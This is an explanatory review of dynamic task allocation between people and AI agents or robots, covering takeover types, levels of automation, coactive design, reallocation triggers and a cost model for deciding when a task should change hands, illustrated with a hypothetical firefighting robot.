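# Dynamic task allocation between humans and AI agents as a safeguard against failures and unexpected events

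## What is dynamic task allocation, and what can it protect against?

Dynamic task allocation means deciding during the work, not only at the design stage, which team member does each task. It can safeguard a team of people and machines because a person can take over a task when the machine fails at it, and the machine can take over when the person cannot act. Engineers and psychologists have studied it in aircraft, automated cars, surveillance drones and naval vessels, and more recently in teams that include AI agents, which are programs or robots that pursue a goal with some independence.

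In a hypothetical example of dynamic task allocation, a fire brigade sends a tracked robot into a burning warehouse to look for a missing worker. The commander stands outside with a control panel and a radio link. At first the robot steers itself with a laser rangefinder and scans each room with a heat camera, while the commander chooses which rooms to search first. Then soot covers the rangefinder. The robot stops and warns the commander, who steers it by hand using its video camera. A few minutes later a concrete wall cuts the radio link, so the commander can no longer see the video or steer. The robot resumes steering and backs slowly along the path its wheel counters recorded until the signal returns.

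Finding the worker is a function, something the team must achieve whoever does it. Steering, scanning and choosing the next room are tasks, pieces of work that one member does and another might take on. The commander and the robot form a human-agent team, which consists of one or more people and one or more AI agents or robots whose tasks depend on one another. Some researchers define the term more narrowly. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) repeats a definition under which the human members must also regard the agent as an independent entity with considerable power to decide. The warehouse robot would meet that condition for a while, but arguably not once the commander was steering.

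Under static allocation, designers permanently assign steering to either the robot or the commander. Soot ends the search if the robot is steering, and the concrete wall ends it if the commander is. *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2020) describes dynamic allocation as allocation at run-time that depends on current circumstances.

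A reallocation is any change in who does a task. A takeover occurs when one party assumes a task that the other was doing, and a handover is the passing of a task together with the information the receiver needs. The commander got a handover of sorts, in the form of a warning and a video picture. The link was already down when the robot had to steer by itself, so it got no handover and had to have everything it needed on board beforehand.

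### Who starts the change, and who ends up with the task

*A review and framework of control authority transitions in automated driving* (Lu and de Winter, 2015) sorts reallocations by who initiates the change and who has control afterwards. Combining these gives four kinds of transfer, shown here with examples from driving.

| | The person ends up with the task | The machine ends up with the task |
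|---|---|---|
| **The person starts the change** | A driver notices that the automation has missed an obstacle and takes the wheel | A driver switches the automation on |
| **The machine starts the change** | The car detects an accident ahead that it cannot handle and calls on the driver | The driver has a heart attack and the car takes control |

Both changes in the warehouse belong in the lower row. In an override, a person reverses the machine's action or its choice of who does a task. It would have been an override if the commander had seen the robot scrape a shelf and taken the controls.

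The party that starts a change and also receives the task is usually prepared for it. Problems are more likely when one party starts the change and the other has to take over the task. Lu and de Winter regard cases where the car starts the change and the driver must take over as the most prone to serious accidents, and they suggest that this is why most driving-simulator experiments have examined them. They also relay a requirement that whoever starts a change should know what the other party can do at that moment. This is hard to meet. The warehouse robot, for example, cannot tell whether its commander is looking at the control panel or talking to an ambulance crew.

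Some interventions don't reallocate a task. A driver who raises the set speed of a cruise control without switching it off changes the machine's task, but the machine still performs it. A later version of the scheme, in *Human factors of transitions in automated driving*, has six types because it also separates changes the situation requires from those it doesn't, such as when a driver takes the wheel for pleasure.

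Designs differ in who can reassign tasks. In adaptive allocation, the machine decides when to reassign them, and in adaptable allocation, the person does. In mixed-initiative allocation, either can reassign tasks.

### Doing the work, supervising it and standing by

A person who has given a task to a machine still has work to do. Van der Waa and his co-authors distinguish direct work, which brings the team closer to its goal, from indirect work, which makes the team better at getting there. Supervision and standby are both indirect work. A supervisor watches another team member for events that call for intervention, while a member on standby is ready to receive a task but doesn't watch the work. For example, a commander supervising a robot watches its video feed, but one on standby directs the fire crews and turns to the robot when it calls.

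In their driving framework, Lu and de Winter make the same distinction by assigning a number to the level of human monitoring required. They describe three states in which the car does all the steering and speed control. The required level is 1 where the driver must watch permanently, between 0 and 1 where the driver need not watch all the time, and 0 where the driver need not watch at all. Moving between these states leaves the car in control of steering and speed, but it changes the driver's job and how much the driver will know if the car later needs help.

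That knowledge is called situation awareness: knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A person on standby can attend to other work but loses some of this awareness. Standby can also restrict where people can be. TU Delft's *Team Design Patterns*, an overview of reusable schemes for dividing and passing on work, includes a disaster response scheme in which the operator has to stay near the workstation whenever an event might require immediate action.

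How closely a person must attend to a machine depends on what the machine can do unaided, and a paper by van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019), on military human-agent teams, distinguishes four working relationships on that basis:

- In *parallel task performance*, members find, organise and do their own tasks, coordinating with the others but needing no help.
- In *management by exception*, members work independently until something goes wrong. Then they ask for help, or a teammate notices the breakdown and offers it.
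- In *training*, members are still learning the work and the team, and need constant monitoring and feedback.
- In *tasking*, members can do a task once someone gives it to them but cannot work out what to do next.

A team has to be ready to change its relationship with its machine. According to the paper, most artificial agents can work without assistance only under particular circumstances; at other times they perform worse or malfunction altogether. The warehouse robot begins close to tasking, since the commander picks the rooms and the robot searches them. Under management by exception, the same robot might use a good map of the building to pick its own rooms and call for help only when stuck. If the map then became corrupted while the motors and cameras still worked, the robot could still search rooms but could no longer pick them sensibly, and the team would have to go back to tasking.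 Otherwise, the commander would be relying on the robot to call for help when it had no way to recognise that it needed any.

The human's role can change sharply. In one of the paper's scenarios, a swarm of drones watches the surroundings of a small military base, choosing its own sensors and flight paths. The base commander has little to do and so has low situation awareness. When the drones meet an anomaly they cannot handle, the commander has to regain that awareness quickly and decide what to do next.

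In another scenario, closer to the lost radio link, a ship's crew hunts for mines with a swarm of underwater vehicles. Water limits communication, so the vehicles may have to solve problems alone. The paper proposes settling work agreements in advance. These are explicit obligations and prohibitions, such as a duty to notify a person about a possible hostile target or a ban on flying over a village. Such an agreement could have required the warehouse robot to retrace its path whenever the signal failed. However, someone has to foresee the problem before communication fails.

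### From fixed lists to human-agent teams

An early approach to allocation was to list what people and machines each did better. In 1951 American psychologists planning research on air traffic control compared people with the machines of their day. They judged people better at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising and reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and machines better at speed, power, routine work, deduction and doing several things at once. Engineers came to call this the Fitts list, and could read it as advice to give each function permanently to whichever side did it better, a reading that later drew heavy criticism. The psychologists also doubted that a person could watch over a complex automatic machine and step in when it broke down, an arrangement that has since become common. They proposed that machines should monitor people instead.

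The next step was to grade the division of labour. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulators, and their work gave the field a scale of ten levels of automation. In shortened form the levels run as follows:

1. The person decides and acts without help.
2. The computer lays out all the options.
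3. The computer cuts them down to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation once the person approves.
6. The computer leaves a limited time for a veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and always reports afterwards.
8. The computer acts and reports if the person asks.
9. The computer acts and itself determines whether to report.
10. The computer decides and acts alone, ignoring the person.

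A single number gives little information about a system that does several things. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore distinguished types of automation as well as levels. The types correspond to four stages of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, a robot can scan for heat entirely by itself but leave the choice of the next room to its commander. They also argued that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing them. A commander who no longer steers the robot, for instance, has to supervise it.

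Gao and colleagues report that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the scales because a single line from manual to automatic wrongly implies that more automation must mean less human control. He prefers to treat automation and human control as separate dimensions. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research needs by a committee of the US National Academies, reports the criticism that the scales assume a fixed division of work and treat people and machines as interchangeable. It also reports the reply that a system's level can change over time. That reply is fair, but a list of ten levels gives designers no rule for when to move from one to another.

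Research on adaptive automation took up that problem. The National Academies trace the idea to work by the engineer William Rouse in 1988, and they describe its aim as adding periods of manual work to automated tasks so that people stay engaged and keep their skills. This is somewhat different from rescue, because handing a task to a person could be useful even when nothing had failed. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, discuss the origins of adaptive automation alongside research on classifying an operator's functional state. The two are related because a machine that hands a task to a person should have some estimate of whether that person is fit to receive it.

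As machines became more self-sufficient, researchers began to describe them as team members and to add what teams need, such as shared awareness, explanations and work agreements, but they kept using the levels. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) uses eight named levels to design the supervision of uncrewed naval boats. The designers first built one interface for "task delegation", where the person picks from the system's proposals, and another for "goal delegation", where the system generates tasks and acts on its own. Two naval experts tried both in a scenario of growing time pressure, and neither interface was preferred throughout. The designers then mixed the levels, leaving most observation and interpretation to the system and requiring human approval for actions that were critical to safety or might escalate a conflict. Two further experts favoured the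 mixture. Four experts provide little evidence, and the proposed design also lets a critical action go ahead when a visible countdown expires without a veto, which is weak approval if the operator is busy elsewhere.

### Three kinds of trouble

Reallocation can help with three kinds of trouble, which have to be detected in different ways. In the simplest, one party fails because a sensor breaks, software crashes, a radio link drops, or a driver loses consciousness. On-board diagnostics can catch some of these failures, and the other party can then take over if it has its own means of doing the task. The commander could steer because the video camera did not depend on the rangefinder. If soot had covered both, the commander could not have seen where to steer either, and the best remaining outcome would have been a safe fallback state, a condition that a system reaches by itself when nobody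 takes over, such as a car stopped out of traffic. Handing over a task also adds time, effort and risk, which together are called the switching cost. During a fire, a minute spent working out what is happening may matter more than who steers better.

Sometimes every component works, but the situation is outside the range the system was designed for. Suppose the robot's software learned to recognise people from images of adults in plain view, and the missing worker lies under a collapsed tarpaulin. The robot scans the room, finds nobody and moves on without reporting a fault. Lu and de Winter describe similar cases in simulator studies, where the automation missed a traffic sign or an obstacle and the driver had to notice. A car that detects its own limits can at least warn the driver. The National Academies expect people to monitor AI systems poorly, particularly when they have other tasks,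 and call for methods that help them detect situations the system was not trained for. Van Diggelen and colleagues point out that fast-changing surroundings make it harder to tell when a system is nearing its limits.

A decision can also be morally sensitive, meaning that it may affect people's welfare, rights or values enough to call for moral judgement. This can happen when the machine is working properly and the situation is technically routine, so no diagnostic raises an alarm. For example, the robot may find two people in different rooms and have time to lead out only one. Van der Waa and colleagues give the example of a surveillance drone that could profile a passer-by, which would intrude on that person's privacy, or refrain, which might make others less safe. Someone has to do what they call moral supervision, which means recognising the situation, identifying the values at stake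 and judging whether they matter enough to require a moral decision.

They argue in their paper that people should remain in control of such decisions and responsible for them, a condition known as meaningful human control. But there isn't always time to consult a person. A surgical robot may have to respond to a sudden bleed before it can pass the choice to the surgeon, whereas a drone deciding where to patrol on a quiet day can wait for an answer. If the warehouse robot found its two people after the radio link had failed, the commander could influence the choice only through instructions given before the robot went in.

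## Who should do what, and who should stand ready?

A team that can reassign tasks still needs to know who starts with each task and who could take it over. Designers have mostly followed one of three principles: give each task to whoever does it better, automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people, or design the work so that people and machines support each other.

### Comparison and leftovers

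The Fitts list of 1951 is the model for dividing work by comparing what people and machines do better. Engineers nicknamed it MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". The psychologists who wrote it warned that nobody could foresee what machines would eventually do and that cost, training and the need to maintain skills might also matter. Paul Fitts, who edited their report, later called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

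De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, still defend the list. They treat it as a theory of how engineers actually divide work, not a procedure for dividing it. Engineers automate a function when the machine outperforms the person and otherwise have little reason to. The theory is crude, but it fits much of what happened in aviation, robotics and driving. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, saw little progress in more than 60 years on how to allocate functions between people and machines.

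Under the leftover principle, designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), Licklider already described operators whose main job was to do whatever had proved infeasible to automate. In the warehouse, the commander might be left with judging whether a ceiling is about to fall, freeing the robot from a tangle of cable and dealing with every breakdown. These tasks have little in common except that engineers could not automate them. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge argued that automation can enlarge the problems of the human operator instead of removing them. The aerospace engineer Amy Pritchett, quoted by the Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre, says that people's tasks become rarer and harder as the technology advances, yet they still have to recognise when to step in. They may also have lost some of the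 skill and awareness they need to do so.

### Two objections

In 1963 Nehemiah Jordan accepted the facts in the Fitts lists but objected to how engineers used them. To compare a person with a machine, an engineer must describe the person's work in terms that also fit a machine, such as force, speed and accuracy. But once engineers can describe a task that exactly, they can usually build a machine that does it better, so the comparison tends to "design the man out of the system". Jordan thought that people and machines should complement each other, since people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are consistent but inflexible.

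De Winter and Dodou reply that the list credited people with abilities that nobody could describe mechanically, such as reasoning from particular cases to general rules. They acknowledged in 2011 that machine learning had given computers a form of such reasoning, and their reply has become less convincing as computers have become far better at it. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) complains, much as Jordan did, that the discipline tried from the beginning to make people perform as reliably as the machines it compared them with.

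Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject the assumption that a machine can take over a task without changing the rest of the work. Like Parasuraman and colleagues, they argue that automation changes people's work, and they add that it forces people to adapt their skills and routines. When the warehouse robot steers itself, for example, the commander has to learn how it steers and how it looks when it is about to get stuck. The commander no longer learns the layout of the building by driving through it, and will lack that knowledge when the rangefinder fails. Dekker and Woods would ask "How do we make them get along together?" rather than who does what.

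This is a good question, but it doesn't help an engineer decide whether to install steering software. De Winter and Dodou make the same criticism of theories of complementarity in general, and add that such theories are hard to test. Comparing abilities still helps identify hard limits. For example, a robot that cannot open doors should not be assigned to open one alone, however well the team works together.

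Comparing a person's and a robot's abilities only to choose the better one can overlook what they could do together. Ali, Tilbury and Robert (2022), in *Considerations for Task Allocation in Human-Robot Teams*, imagine a 50-pound item, a person who can lift 20 pounds and a robot that can lift 40. Under a simple comparison, either the robot gets the job and may damage itself and the item, or the item stays on the floor, even though the two could lift it together. Abilities also grow with practice and shrink with fatigue or disuse, and a team may meet a task that nobody has rated. A comparison is therefore most useful when it covers this robot and this commander in the present conditions, including how each could help the other as well as what each can do alone.

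### Coactive design

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, turned mutual support into a design method. They distinguish hard dependencies, where one member cannot do a task without another, from soft ones, where help is optional but makes the work faster or more dependable. A warning about a loose floorboard is soft support. In outline, the designers work as follows:

1. They list the subtasks, with the knowledge, sensing, skills and resources that each requires.
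2. For each subtask they set out the possible arrangements, such as the robot performing with the person in support, and the reverse.
3. They rate every member in every role, using four colours.
4. They read across each row to find where one member could make up for another's weakness.
5. For each kind of support they want, they work out what the members must be able to observe about each other, predict about each other and direct in each other.
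6. They build it and check the other rows again, because a new feature can destroy support somewhere else.

The colours have different meanings for the member doing the task and the member helping.

| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the task alone | Can make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Can make it more reliable |
| Orange | Can do part of it, but needs help | Must help if the task is to succeed |
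| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

Johnson and his co-authors illustrate the fifth step with a robot that Terrence Fong described in 2001. It could avoid obstacles but could not always tell whether one was passable. A person could help only if they could see the obstacle, the robot asked before driving on, and the answer changed what the robot did. Fong used a handheld screen that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself.

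The same method applies to the warehouse. Suppose the robot steers by its rangefinder and finds warm objects with its heat camera, but its software cannot tell a person from a hot machine. The commander's panel shows the video and a floor plan with the robot's position, but not the heat image. Then the video camera fails. In this hypothetical table, an arrow marks each rating that the failure changes.

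| Subtask | Robot performs | Commander supports | Commander performs | Robot supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the next room | Yellow | Yellow | Green | Green |
| Steer to it | Yellow | Yellow → red | Yellow → red | Yellow → red |
| Find warm objects | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| Tell whether one is a person | Red | Red | Orange → red | Orange → red |

Before the failure, the robot and the commander can back each other up in choosing rooms and steering. Finding warm objects has no backup even then, so a broken heat camera would stop that part of the search. Identifying a person requires both of them, because the commander has to interpret a picture that only the robot can get close enough to take.

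After the failure, the robot steers as well as before, so the commander may not realise that the steering has lost its backup. Soot on the rangefinder would now strand the robot. Identification stops at once. The robot can still find warm objects, but neither it nor the commander can tell which of them is the missing worker.

One remedy is to put the heat picture on the commander's panel. The commander could then judge warm objects by their outlines and catch some that the software missed. This wouldn't help if the heat camera broke, since the commander and the software would both be relying on it.

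### The method in a robotics contest

Johnson's team used coactive design in the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Each team operated a simulated humanoid robot that had to cross rough ground, drive a car and connect a hose to a spigot. The organisers imposed a communication delay of at least half a second, too long for an operator to help the robot keep its balance. Because walking had no human backup, the team put a lot of work into making the walking software reliable. The team wrote no software to recognise the hose, because a person could do that easily.

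At one stage the team removed a backup by automating a task. The developers recorded the actions of a successful hose grasp and had the robot replay them as a script. The robot could not check its own grasp, and the operator had no chance to check it during the replay. After many failures, the developers let the operator preview each step, and later also change, repeat or skip it. In the five hose runs of the contest, the team used 50 of these scripts, and the operator intervened in half of them. Eight scripts failed at their task, and the team recovered from all eight failures.

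The team placed first of 26, with 52 of 60 possible points to the runner-up's 39. This is limited evidence for the method, because nobody tested the same team without it, and a skilled operator or better walking software could explain part of the lead. The record of the scripts is more informative about backups, because it shows that the team used them when the automation failed.

### What a backup needs

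A yellow or green rating means that a member can do a task under the conditions the designers had in mind. But when the robot gets stuck, the commander can take over steering only if they are able to steer this robot in this building, have current information about its location and surroundings, and have the authority, time, and working controls to do so.

The information has to include the recent past. The 1951 report warned that controllers could not decide intelligently in an emergency unless they understood the traffic at that moment and just before it. Similarly, a commander who looks up from a conversation to see smoke filling the screen may not know which way the robot came in, even if they are an excellent driver.

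A team member who is competent and understands the problem can still be the wrong backup if they do not have, or should not have, the authority to act. Johnson and colleagues cite a field study of scientists working with a robot in a desert, where only the robot could perform certain actions and the scientists could not overrule it. Ali and colleagues add that where lives are at risk, allocation has to consider who ethically should be allowed to do a task as well as who is able to.

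How quickly a person must step in depends on the task. With the half-second delay in the contest, a person could not help with balance but had plenty of time to correct a grasp. The warehouse robot can wait while the commander finds the controls, provided it has stopped somewhere safe.

Rarely used controls can turn out to be essential, even ones that a designer might well remove to simplify the interface. In the contest's hose runs, the operator gave 99% of arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen. The other 1% required control of individual joints, and without that option the team would have failed three of the five runs. In a driving run, the car left the road and the jolt moved the robot out of position, so its automatic method of selecting reverse failed. The operator could see what had gone wrong and had another way to engage reverse.

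The same conditions apply when a machine backs up a person. The warehouse robot could retrace its path after the radio link failed because it had recorded the path, had permission to move without orders, and controlled its own motors. Task assignment needs a backup too. Ali and colleagues warn that when software normally assigns tasks, people may be poorly prepared to take over if it becomes unavailable.

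### Teammates who propose changes

Team members, as well as designers, can compare abilities. Schadd, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2022), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That, Dave*, studied a team design pattern in which members propose reallocations. A member who encounters a task considers whether a teammate should do it and, if so, sends a request. The first member keeps the task unless the teammate accepts, so a refused request does not leave the task without an owner.

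The software agents in the study used simple rules to decide whether to accept a request. In the version for a damaged ship, an idle agent accepted any request. A busy agent declined if the requester was more skilled, if the task was too far away, or if its own task list was too much longer than the requester's.

The researchers first tested teams of five software agents, without people, on a simulated ship with fires, leaks, casualties and broken equipment. Four agents each specialised in one kind of repair, and the fifth was moderately good at all of them. Each type of team completed 100 runs of an easy scenario and 100 of a difficult one. On average, teams that exchanged repairs based on skill took 46% less time than teams with a fixed division of repairs in the easy scenario and 43% less in the difficult one. Teams whose agents also considered distance and workload saved less time, 42%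 in the easy scenario and 34% in the difficult one. The researchers suspect they chose poor thresholds for when an agent should decline a repair. All these agents knew each other's skills perfectly, which is rare in real teams.

The main experiment tested whether explanations help people acquire such knowledge. A refusal without an explanation is hard to learn from, because it could mean that the agent lacks the skill, that someone else is better suited or that the agent is busy. The researchers recruited 44 people but analysed data from only 36 because of technical problems. Each participant worked with two software agents on the ship task and on a simulated search for victims in damaged buildings. The agents explained their requests and answers in one task but not in the other, and the researchers balanced the order.

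After working with agents that explained themselves, participants were better at predicting when an agent would request, accept or refuse a task. They scored an average of 0.74, compared with 0.59 without explanations, where 1 meant every answer was correct. They also gave more valid reasons for exchanging tasks, 7.67 per person compared with 4.67. They were not significantly better at picking the best agent for a task, and they did not rate the teamwork as more fluent. The paper's text reports no significant effect of explanations on mental effort, but its statistical table shows one.

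Schadd and his co-authors conclude that the explanations did not improve team performance, but the performance results they report for the human teams are questionnaire ratings, not completion times or counts of finished tasks. Every participant's team could exchange tasks, so the experiment cannot show whether a human-agent team does better with reallocation than without it. The agents did not break down, and participants could see their teammates throughout, unlike a commander outside a burning warehouse. The study supports using explanations to learn how a teammate will respond to a request, but it does not show whether that knowledge helps when something fails.

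### A ladder of trust

Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024) propose a "ladder of trust", in which team members keep running scores of how far they trust each other and the team uses these scores when it reallocates tasks. They define trust as a combination of capability (whether a member can do the task now), predictability (how likely it is to succeed) and integrity (whether it serves the team's goals and respects moral and legal limits). If teammates distrust the most capable member, the team might choose the next most suitable one, provided that member would also stay within those limits.

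To score ability, they convert the colours of coactive design into points, from 3 for green down to 0 for red, and add them up. Their example has four software agents in a maze. A "collector" that gathers tokens and a "neutral" agent that helps its teammates each total 9 points as performers. But the neutral agent scores 0 for gathering tokens, so it cannot replace the collector at that task. A total may indicate how versatile a member is, but to choose a backup the team needs the rating for the specific task.

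The evidence for the proposal is thin. Baber and his colleagues assigned the ratings themselves and ran a simulation with no human participants. They report that the combined trust score rose and fell during the mission, as they had assumed it would, but give no figures on whether using the score led to faster escapes or fewer failures.

Ali and colleagues describe a way to base trust on performance instead. Their method starts with an uncertain estimate of what an agent can do and updates it after each success or failure. For instance, someone who has seen a robot lift 75 pounds and struggle with 80 has good reason to trust it with 25 but not with 100. Finding a limit this way requires letting the robot reach it, which is easier in training than in an emergency such as a fire.

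## When should a task change hands?

A trigger is a condition that starts a reallocation, such as a broken sensor or signs of strain in the operator. It does not determine who has the authority to act on it. A framework for adaptive systems by Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) also separates the trigger from the change that follows. In the warehouse, the same alarm could lead to the commander taking over all steering or only to the robot slowing down.

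There are five main kinds of trigger, and each can miss a real problem or raise a false alarm. The table gives hypothetical examples from the warehouse.

| Trigger | What the system measures | A miss | A false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical event | Whether a listed event has happened, such as the loss of the rangefinder | The robot snags on a cable, which is not on the list | A splash of water blinds the rangefinder for a second |
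| Performance | Progress or mistakes, such as rooms searched per minute | The robot searches quickly but overlooks people | One very large room slows the search |
| Workload or bodily signals | The commander's heart rate, pupils or eye movements | The commander is overloaded but their heart rate stays steady | The commander has just run up some stairs |
| A model's prediction | Expected workload or error, given the work and a model of the commander | The commander tires sooner than predicted | The commander skips a routine step for a good reason |
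| The machine's own uncertainty | The probability that its answer is wrong | The software is confident that nobody is under the tarpaulin | The software is unsure of an answer that is right |

A morally sensitive situation can be a trigger too, if something or someone recognises it.

### From alarms to predictions

Critical events are the easiest trigger to build. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, writes them as if-then rules: if event E occurs while the person has function F, the automation takes over F. The system has to detect the event but doesn't have to infer the operator's mental state. Aegis, a combat system on naval ships, uses a small set of such rules. In one mode the operator controls everything, in another the system prepares a weapon and the operator presses the fire button, and in a third the system defends the ship alone because a person might not react in time.

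The rules cover only events that somebody listed, and detectors make mistakes. TCAS, an aircraft system that warns of mid-air collisions, can instruct pilots to climb, and they should begin within five seconds. The instruction is occasionally unnecessary, and pilots may disregard it if they are sure it is wrong, but five seconds gives them little time to decide. A correct alarm can also come at a bad moment. If an engine catches fire during takeoff, the aircraft may keep the fire bell silent until it has climbed to, say, 400 feet. Designers therefore have to choose when to alert people to a trigger as well as how to detect it.

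Another weakness of critical-event rules is that they assume the operator's workload becomes too high when the event occurs. Inagaki points out that the same event may affect different operators very differently. Measuring performance is a more direct way to detect that an operator needs help, but it detects a problem only after performance has suffered. If the commander has already steered the robot into a shelf, help with steering comes late.

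One way around this is to use a leading indicator, a sign that tends to appear before the trouble. Inagaki cites a 1999 experiment in which Kaber and Riley used worsening performance on a secondary task as the signal to help with the primary one, and found that the help was beneficial. People under pressure often protect the task they consider most important and neglect the rest, so the neglected task can give the earlier warning.

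Bodily signals such as pupil size and heart rate are attractive for a similar reason. Sensors can record them continuously, even when a supervisor thinks hard for minutes without pressing a button. But the sensors can react to brief fluctuations that don't matter, and some operators dislike constant monitoring. The system also has to identify which part of the work is causing the high workload. If the commander is struggling to follow the video, software that takes over the radio messages may not help much.

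Models of the operator can predict such conflicts. Under multiple resource theory, two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same mental resources. Steering by video and reading a floor plan both require spatial attention, while listening to a spoken report mainly requires language. Other models infer what the operator intends. The software compares the operator's actions with scripts for known tasks. If an action fits no script, the software looks for a plan that would explain it, and if it finds none, it passes the action to an error monitor. Emergencies call for a lot of improvisation, and the software could easily send an improvised but sensible action to the monitor.

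A machine can also monitor itself. Many classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, attach a probability to each answer, so a low probability can trigger a handover to a human with little extra computation. But a classifier can give a wrong answer a high probability when a case differs from anything in its training data, which is when help would be most useful.

### Experiments on workload triggers

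Experiments support adapting to the operator's state, but the result depends on how the system responds to the trigger. In *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, Lagu tested two triggers, the operator's performance and heart rate, each with either complete or partial reallocation of the function. Adaptive allocation reduced errors, but combining heart rate with partial reallocation produced nearly 114% more errors than the other three combinations, which did not differ significantly from one another.

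Heart rate worked about as well as performance as a trigger when the system reallocated the whole function, so the results don't show that it is a bad trigger. It may have done worse with partial reallocation because a partial change leaves the operator with an unfamiliar mix of duties at a moment of strain, but the error counts cannot confirm this. They do show that testing a trigger separately from the response it sets off can be misleading.

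A system can also combine triggers. Park, Trafton and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive automation and cue invocation*, tested a model of operator overload that uses both critical events and eye movements, which indicate where the operator is attending. People made fewer errors when this model triggered the automation than when the automation started at inaccurate times. Inaccurate timing is a weak baseline, but the result suggests that the benefit depends on when help arrives and not merely on receiving it.

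*What to Automate* (2013) warns that changing the level of automation may temporarily lower the operator's performance. Even when a trigger correctly detects high workload, the change it starts may therefore make performance worse at first. The change is worthwhile only if the team's later gains outweigh that drop.

### Is the change worth its cost?

A simple rule is to compare the gain from a better performer with the loss from switching. Suppose an agent's mistakes cause a loss of *a* per hour, a person's would cause a loss of *h* per hour, and *T* hours of work remain. A handover takes *d* hours, during which the agent keeps working, and the switch itself causes a loss of *c*.

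If the agent keeps the task, the total loss is *aT*. If the person takes over, the agent first loses *ad*, the person then loses *h(T − d)*, and the team pays *c*. Switching is better when

*aT > ad + h(T − d) + c*,

which simplifies to

*(a − h)(T − d) > c*.

The left side is the improvement per hour multiplied by the hours in which the team benefits from it.

For example, suppose the fire is out and the robot is labelling damaged stock for the insurer. It mislabels six pallets an hour, and an employee would mislabel two. Briefing the employee takes an hour. The warehouse manager considers the disruption as bad as ten mislabelled pallets. So *a* = 6, *h* = 2, *d* = 1 and *c* = 10.

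- With five hours left, (6 − 2)(5 − 1) = 16, which exceeds 10, so the manager should switch. The robot would lose 30 if it carried on, compared with 24 after a switch.
- With three hours left, (6 − 2)(3 − 1) = 8, which does not exceed 10, so the robot should continue. It would lose 18, compared with 20 after a switch.

Replacing the robot is worthwhile only if more than three and a half hours remain. If the manager starts deciding with five hours left and takes two hours, only three remain, so replacement is no longer worthwhile, even though the robot is just as bad as before.

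The rule can also account for false alarms. Suppose the manager doesn't know whether the robot is faulty but has received an alarm that is correct with probability *p*. If the alarm is false, the robot is as accurate as the employee and switching gains nothing. With five hours left, the expected gain is 16*p*, so switching is worthwhile only if the alarm is more than 62.5% likely to be correct. If the handover caused a smaller loss, a less reliable alarm would justify switching.

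Whether to switch also depends on what the agent does during the handover. If the robot could pause for that hour without causing other losses, it would avoid six mislabelled pallets. Switching would then be better even with three hours left, with a loss of 14 instead of the 18 from not switching. In a moving car, however, a period in which nobody steers could do far more harm than the automation's mistakes.

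Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, extend this calculation to tasks where control can change at every step. At each step they add up penalties for what happens in the environment, for whichever party has control, and for any change of control. An algorithm finds who should have control at the last step and works backwards to the first. If two ways of dividing control perform equally well and give the person the same amount of control, it selects the one with fewer changes, because every change burdens the person.

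Their algorithm can also learn how well each party performs. It keeps a range of plausible estimates for how the person and the machine act and how the surroundings respond, and it chooses the plan that would be best under the most favourable estimates. This leads it to try parties it knows little about. Balazadeh Meresht and his co-authors prove that the algorithm's total shortfall, compared with always knowing the best plan, grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average shortfall per step shrinks. In simulated driving around obstacles, the method did better than general algorithms that don't separate learning about the drivers from learning about the road.

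On a real road, learning this way could mean giving control to a driver of unknown ability in order to find out how good they are. The method also makes the simplifying assumption that a switch doesn't change how anyone behaves, which fits poorly with the temporary drop described in *What to Automate*.

### Separate thresholds for leaving and returning

Because each handover carries a penalty, the best choice depends partly on who already has the task. Suppose the labelling job has 11 hours left, and a handover in either direction still takes one hour and counts as 10 mistakes. A change is worthwhile only if the new performer makes at least *c/(T − d)* = 10/10 = 1 fewer mistake per hour. The employee still makes two mistakes an hour, so the robot should lose the task if its rate rises above three, and get it back only if its rate falls below one. Between those thresholds, whoever has the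 task should keep it.

Suppose the manager uses a single threshold of two mistakes an hour, and four checks estimate the robot's rate at 1.8, 2.2, 1.9 and 2.3. The task passes to the employee at the second check, back to the robot at the third and to the employee again at the fourth. Those three changes cost as much as 30 mislabelled pallets, although the robot's and employee's rates never differ by more than 0.3 mistakes an hour. With thresholds of one and three, the robot keeps the task throughout. Engineers call the gap between the two thresholds hysteresis, and thermostats use it to avoid turning the heating on and off every few seconds.

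If the robot's rate settles at 2.9, the gap means that the robot keeps a task the employee would do slightly better. A wider gap prevents more unnecessary changes but also leaves more tasks with the worse performer. A designer would therefore want a narrow gap where handing over a task takes little effort, and a lower threshold for removing the agent where its mistakes are dangerous.

Returning the task to the robot also requires different evidence, because once the employee is labelling the pallets, a low recent error count might only mean that the robot has been idle. The manager could test the robot on a sample that the employee has already checked, or wait until a technician has repaired it.

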